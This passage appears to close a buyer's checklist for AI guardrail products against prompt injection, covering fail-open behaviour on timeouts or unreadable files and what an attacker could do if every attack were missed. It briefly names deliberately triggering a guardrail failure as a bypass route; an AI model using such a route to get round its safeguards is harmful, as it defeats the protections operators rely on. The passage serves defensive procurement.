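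9. What happens when the guardrail times out or receives a file it can't read? If the answer is that the message goes through, an attacker may be able to cause the failure deliberately.
10. What could an attacker do in our system if your guardrail missed every attack? The supplier can't answer this without knowing the buyer's tools and permissions, and a good one will ask about them. David C advises buyers to beware of any supplier who claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for one who can explain how its product reduces the risk.
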